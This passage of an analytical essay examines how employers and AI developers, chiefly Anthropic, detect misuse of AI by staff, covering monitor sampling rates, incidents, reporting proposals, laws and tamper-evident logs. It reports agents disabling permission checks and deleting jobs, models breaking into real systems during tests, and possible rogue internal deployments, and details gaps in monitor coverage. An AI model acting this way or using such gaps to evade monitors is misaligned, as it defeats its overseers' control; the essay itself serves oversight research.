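None of these cases is known to have begun with a complaint from someone whose data an employee had entered. In the hospital cases, patients or their families often reported the problem, but we would expect this difference if people can't tell that their details have gone into a chatbot. No case began with a colleague reporting the use of AI unprompted, even though colleagues in Victoria knew about it. The lawyer there was also a colleague, but found the problem by reading the report.

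KPMG's monitoring comes closest to a planned review of logs. The Victorian department searched its logs systematically, but only after the lawyer raised concerns.

We can't tell from the table what share of AI misuse is found through logs, or even what share of discoveries begin with a log. Monitoring found misuse at two employers, and errors in finished work revealed it at three. The balance is different if we count individual cases, because KPMG's monitoring found 28 in under a year, while the Victorian review of finished documents found 100 suspected ones.

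KPMG's results show that monitoring can find unreported misuse, at least where the rule is simple and the employer knows when it applies. The Victorian case shows that an employer can log every visit to an AI website and still be unable to answer the most important question about a known incident.

### Discoveries that stay private

Published cases probably make logs look less useful than they are, because employers such as hospitals can deal quietly with misuse they find through their own monitoring. Errors in finished work are harder to hide, because a court, a client or a parliamentary committee may read it.

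Both cases in the table that monitoring detected could easily have remained private. KPMG detected the partner's upload in August 2025, but the case drew wide attention only in February 2026, after a senator asked about it and the press reported it. According to The Irish Times, Australia's corporate regulator said that audit firms do not have to report such misconduct, because partners are supposed to report themselves to their professional bodies. The CISA warnings became public about six months after the reported uploads, and only because officials talked to a journalist.

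The size of this bias matters a great deal. If publication depends only on how the employer found the misuse, then

published ratio = true ratio × (chance of publishing a log discovery / chance of publishing an error discovery)

where each ratio is the number of discoveries through logs divided by the number through errors. The published ratio here is 2 to 3. If employers published both kinds equally often, logs would account for 40% of these discoveries. If a discovery through errors were ten times as likely to become public, the true ratio would be 20 to 3, and logs would account for 87%. The factor of ten is invented, and with only five cases the ratio would be very uncertain even if we knew the factor.

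Four of the six employers are public bodies, which may reflect more disclosure rather than more misuse of AI by civil servants. Public bodies answer to legislatures, and some have a legal duty to disclose serious data breaches, as the New South Wales authority did. A private company that finds a client list in an employee's ChatGPT history may have good legal and commercial reasons to say as little as possible.

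Logs may miss most misuse even if they account for most discoveries, because the share of discoveries made through logs doesn't count misuse that nobody discovers. Employers that don't monitor AI use will also have no discoveries from logs to publish or hide.

KPMG has said that it will report the number of AI cheating cases in its annual results. That should reduce the bias towards publicised cases for one firm, provided it counts every confirmed case. The figure would be more useful if KPMG also reported how many tests it monitored, what first revealed each case and how long each took to discover. The New South Wales authority could add its case to the evidence by saying how it learned of the upload.

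## How AI developers monitor their own staff

The KPMG partner used a kind of tool that anyone can use. Employees of AI developers often work with models that are unavailable outside the company, and a few of them maintain the software meant to detect misuse.

### Stronger models with fewer safeguards

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own models, reports that OpenAI's staff could use GPT-4 for six months before its release. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. The company's staff had it for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and then gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, according to Delaney and colleagues. By August Anthropic also had an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 and that it had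 no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

Researchers at these companies also use helpful-only models, which comply with harmful requests. Stix and colleagues expect safeguards inside companies to be weaker in general, because safeguards often make models less capable and companies have less commercial reason to protect their own staff than their customers.

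Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude routinely gets enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, a level of access the company would have rejected outright a year earlier. An employee directing an agent with that access could do serious damage in minutes.

Careful hiring can't solve this, because most known human insiders became harmful after they joined the organisation. Martin and Mercer (2025) report this in *I'm Sorry Dave*, which compares human insiders with AI systems that act against their owners. They add that these insiders typically acquired more access than their job gave them, and warn that many of the usual methods of personnel security have little evidence behind them.

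### What outsiders knew in 2025

Stix and colleagues found very little public information on how AI companies use their own models. They cite Adler for the point that a company can use a model before adding the usual safeguards. In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025), Adler worried that such use was "largely unmonitored" and wanted companies at least to log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs and follow up anything concerning.

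This is weak evidence that companies were failing to monitor their staff, because Adler reviewed only public materials, which can show that a company hasn't described its monitoring but not that it has none. Adler was also writing about AI systems that deceive people or escape. Stix and colleagues explicitly exclude misuse by employees from their scope, though they mention in a footnote that a rogue employee could misuse an internal model directly, or tamper with the training of later models so that those models stay loyal to the employee.

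### What Anthropic monitors

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, which covers events up to 15 July, contains unusually detailed figures. Anthropic used two Claude models to review samples of internal traffic after the fact. The table is based on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review of the document on the security blog ai.rud.is.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
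|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent tools | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Potentially harmful actions in common coding tools | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The monitor with the widest coverage doesn't read the employee's prompt, though it may be able to infer the request from the model's reasoning. Anything it flags goes to the second monitor, which reads the prompt. If the output looks harmless, the prompt will usually go unread.

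Ordinary chat falls in the last row, if the monitors cover it at all, because Anthropic excludes some uses other than coding. Suppose an employee sends 50 improper messages in a chat that involves no tools. If the system samples each message separately, the chance that a monitor reads even one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.0002)^50 ≈ 1%

At the 0.2% rate it would be about 10%. Random sampling at least selects each message independently, so someone who persists for long enough will eventually send one that a monitor reads. This can't happen to an employee whose use the company doesn't log.

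At Anthropic, people read about 50 sessions a week. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's explanation that a second stage of software removes common false alarms and passes the most concerning cases to researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems. This stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185. If most of the 50 weekly cases are still false alarms, the researchers would get about 9,000 cases a week without it. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 40 full-time staff.

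According to thezvi, the second filtering stage discarded many real problems, and in two cases it discarded most of them. The public figures don't include total traffic, so we can't calculate what share of it people review.

Anthropic admits that the system misses some use of agents and that there are simple ways to switch it off. It withheld the details to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March 2026 and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them, and thezvi notes that none of the new weaknesses was as severe as those the company already knew about.

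Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). The same statement describes a failure in human review, the last step of detection. Automated monitors had flagged some of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models, but reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in use for longer.

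### Monitoring agents and monitoring employees

These monitors mainly look for misbehaviour by the AI. According to thezvi, they check whether an agent deceives the user, violates the user's intentions, sabotages its task, weakens security or tries to avoid observation. They also look for anything that contributes to eight dangerous outcomes, such as a model copying itself outside the company.

An employee can misuse an agent that meets all these standards. Suppose a security researcher tells a helpful-only model that a hospital's network is a test system and asks it to plan an attack. The model does what the user wants, deceives nobody and hides nothing. The monitor could still flag the plan as dangerous, but a reviewer would need to know which tests the researcher was supposed to run.

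The measures Anthropic describes for its staff are mostly limits on access:

- It has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to customer data or to model weights, the files that contain a trained model.
- Two people have to approve access to the weights.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to sign in again every hour.
- New controls are meant to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

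ai.rud.is also lists centralised monitoring with anomaly detection, which comes closest to a search for misuse by staff. It appears among ten measures for protecting the weights, and Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. The company says that its current security standard isn't designed to stop sophisticated insiders, and that no leading AI developer can yet do so.

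Anthropic has a more ambitious plan, called "eyes on everything", to collect logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, including concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. It planned to have this in place by the time its models reached a set threshold for automating AI research. In August, thezvi thought the company was not close to completing this and its other planned measures.

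There seem to be no public figures on how many employees Anthropic has flagged, investigated or disciplined for misusing its models, or on the share of helpful-only sessions that anyone reads.

The public accounts also don't show how other companies compare. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of internal models and their monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for which METR received non-public information. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Because that conclusion is about agents, it doesn't show how well the four companies detect misuse by employees.

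### How incidents came to light

After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software use a model. They had used models that were not part of their work, and for about two weeks the key also gave access to Mythos Preview without its biological-weapons filters. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the route to the models had been open for several weeks.

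This may be the same incident that Bloomberg reported that month. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a group from an online forum that reached Mythos Preview using the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Details from a data breach at another company helped the group find the model. The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. The two accounts differ on how the users got in.

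A second problem affected contractors on the same kind of platform. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with Anthropic's models while the filters for biological weapons were off. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Outside firms had vetted these people, many of them poorly. Anthropic says a person with dangerous intentions could probably have got a job as a tester at one of the firms.

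Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could later search them with a newer model. That model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and these can be broken down using The Next Web's figures.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Number that staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Contractors testing the model with dangerous requests | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
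| Other contractors | 62 | 62 |

Staff found a few conversations with possible dangerous uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Keeping the full text was valuable here because the filter's own log was empty for eleven months.

The first row of the table is the most relevant to misuse by employees. Anthropic was investigating contractors, and its own teams presumably had good reasons to send dangerous requests. But an employee misusing a model would appear to have the same reasons. If the company clears transcripts because they came from its own teams, this search can't find misuse by those teams.

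Two other incidents involved AI agents. In the first, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It isn't clear why this employee's use went unlogged. Anthropic says its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees, or all use of its most sensitive clusters.

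In the second, Claude models broke into real computer systems three times during security tests that an outside company ran. Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, and admits that it had usually checked only a sample of the transcripts from such runs. If each incident involved one run, a random check of 1% of the runs would have had about a 3% chance of including at least one of the three.

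| Incident | What first revealed it |
|---|---|
| Contractors used an API key without permission | An outside tip |
| Contractors' traffic had no biological-weapons filters | Not stated |
| An unlogged employee's agents deleted jobs | The damage |
| Models broke into real systems during tests | A search prompted by another company's disclosure |

Routine monitoring is not known to have revealed any of these four incidents. They are a biased sample, because Anthropic highlighted its most serious failures and might not mention a case that its monitoring had caught early. Only one is a clear case of deliberate misuse by people, and those people were contractors. Still, in at least two of the incidents, the company had no useful monitoring record for the period when things went wrong. Anthropic said the missing filters increased the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us".

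### A proposal for reporting on insiders

In an April 2026 guide, Delaney and colleagues propose what AI companies should tell regulators about their internal use of AI. They treat misbehaving AI and malicious insiders as separate threats, and ask for evidence on the means, motive and opportunity of each.

Evidence on insiders' means shows how much more an internal model helps with weapons or cyberattacks than a public one does. Evidence on motive includes background checks, breaches of security rules and the number of people the company has flagged. On opportunity, a company would report how many employees and contractors can use each internal model, train it further or copy its weights, and how many can use versions with reduced safety filters. It would also describe its logging, anomaly detection and any security breaches.

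The guide asks much harder questions about the monitoring of agents than about the monitoring of staff.

| Step in detection | Questions about AI agents | Questions about staff |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | What monitoring is in place? | Does the company log all interactions? |
| Flagging | What share of known bad behaviour does the monitor flag, and how often does it raise false alarms? | Does the company use anomaly detection? |
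| Human review | Who reviews the results? | How many people has the company flagged? |
| Recognising misuse | Does the whole system catch models built to misbehave? | What did security tests of insider scenarios find? |

The questions about staff could miss a near-total failure to review alerts. For example, a hospital that logged everything and had detection software, but reviewed only one alert in a thousand, would do well on the questions about logging and flagging. The number of people flagged wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a low number might only mean that nobody was checking.

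In security tests of insider scenarios, testers could estimate how much misuse a company misses by repeatedly attempting it and counting how often the company notices. The guide doesn't ask for this count. It asks how a company handled a breach after discovery, but not how the company discovered it or how long the breach had lasted.

Four more figures would fill most of the gap:

- the number of alerts about staff
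- the share of those alerts that a person reviewed
- the share of planted test cases that reviewers recognised
- what first revealed each confirmed case

The guide already asks for similar figures on agents, so this would not be a large extension.

Delaney and colleagues want companies to send the part about insiders to regulators in a confidential annex. They argue that publishing details of access rules, monitoring and vetting could show a malicious employee how to get around them, and that companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into their systems) for the same reason.

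The argument for secrecy is convincing for detection rules and known weaknesses, but less so for summary figures. An employee who learns that software reads only 0.02% of ordinary chats could use those chats to ask forbidden questions. By contrast, knowing that a company reviewed 90% of its alerts last year and confirmed four cases would hardly help anyone avoid detection. Publishing a very low review rate could encourage misuse, but it would also put pressure on the company to improve. Secrecy also gives no protection against the engineers who run the monitoring, since they already know its weaknesses.

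A confidential annex is also useful only if someone competent reads it. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the value of reporting depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive.

### Legal duties

Three sets of rules discuss the risks of internal use, and Delaney and colleagues designed their guide to fit all of them.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are worded almost identically. Both require developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework, redacted where necessary, that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. Developers must also consider whether their safeguards are adequate before they use a model extensively inside the company, and report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

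A developer has to follow the plan it publishes, but neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. So a developer could comply without reviewing any particular share of its staff's prompts, unless it had promised to.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more explicit about insiders. Companies that sign it must protect against insider threats, including models that steal their own weights or commit sabotage. They must also tell the European AI Office how they have used a model internally and describe all their security measures. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, which is unclear about whether its duties cover internal use.

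SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if somebody could soon be killed or badly hurt. The EU code allows 2 to 15 days for serious incidents, depending on severity. These deadlines can't help with misuse that a company hasn't found. Anthropic reacted to the contractors' API key within 90 minutes, but only after weeks of not knowing there was anything to report.

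### Who watches the people in charge

Senior staff and the engineers who run the logs are the hardest to monitor. Martin and Mercer note that insiders understand their organisation's security and may have authority over others. A reviewer may hesitate to report a director who decides the reviewer's pay, and an engineer who can edit the log may be able to remove the evidence.

One safeguard is separation of duties, which means that no single person can both carry out a sensitive act and approve or conceal it. Anthropic's two-person rule for model weights is an example. A company could apply the same principle to its monitoring by requiring an engineer who wants to exempt an account from logging to get approval from someone in a different department. The approver has to check each request properly, because a second person adds very little protection if approvals become routine, as the overrides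 in Norwegian hospitals did.

Stix and colleagues recommend that each company have a team to monitor internal use and enforce the rules, and a board to supervise decisions about which models staff can use and how. The team would need a way to report cases involving senior staff to someone outside those people's chain of command.

A tamper-evident log makes it possible to detect later changes. The software calculates a short fingerprint for each entry from the text of that entry and the fingerprint of the one before:

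fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Each entry in the usage log has a fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it. The calculation uses a function for which it is practically impossible to find two inputs with the same result, so if somebody alters entry 500, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. An engineer who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as an auditor, who can later check whether the log still produces it. The auditor doesn't need to see any prompts.

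This protects only existing entries, so it would not have helped in Anthropic's two logging failures, where the software never wrote the records. A daily test message, harmless but designed to trigger the biological-weapons filter, would have exposed the failure on the contractors' platform on the first day instead of after eleven months, because no flag would have appeared. Running the same test from randomly chosen staff accounts would show whose use the company doesn't log, provided the people who manage the exemptions don't know which accounts the testers will choose.

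Outside auditors can check staff monitoring more thoroughly than employees can, if the company gives them access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a non-public document from Anthropic, which included an internal review and some results of the company's monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up. An auditor of staff monitoring would need similar access to alerts, investigations and the list of exempt accounts. The auditor could also choose its own sample of senior staff's sessions to review, which an employee might not dare to do.

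Anthropic tried a quicker check by having an instance of Mythos 5 compare a draft of the August report with internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes and, according to The Next Web, included criticism of the company for completely redacting an incident that the model rated among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave. A model that the company trains and controls can't replace an independent auditor, but Anthropic published the criticism, so readers at least know that the incident happened.

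Politicians can ask questions but may not get full answers. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar (2026) lists questions that Anthropic had failed to answer fully about the break-ins during its security tests, including whether it could confirm that there had been only three. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but had not done so when the August report came out.
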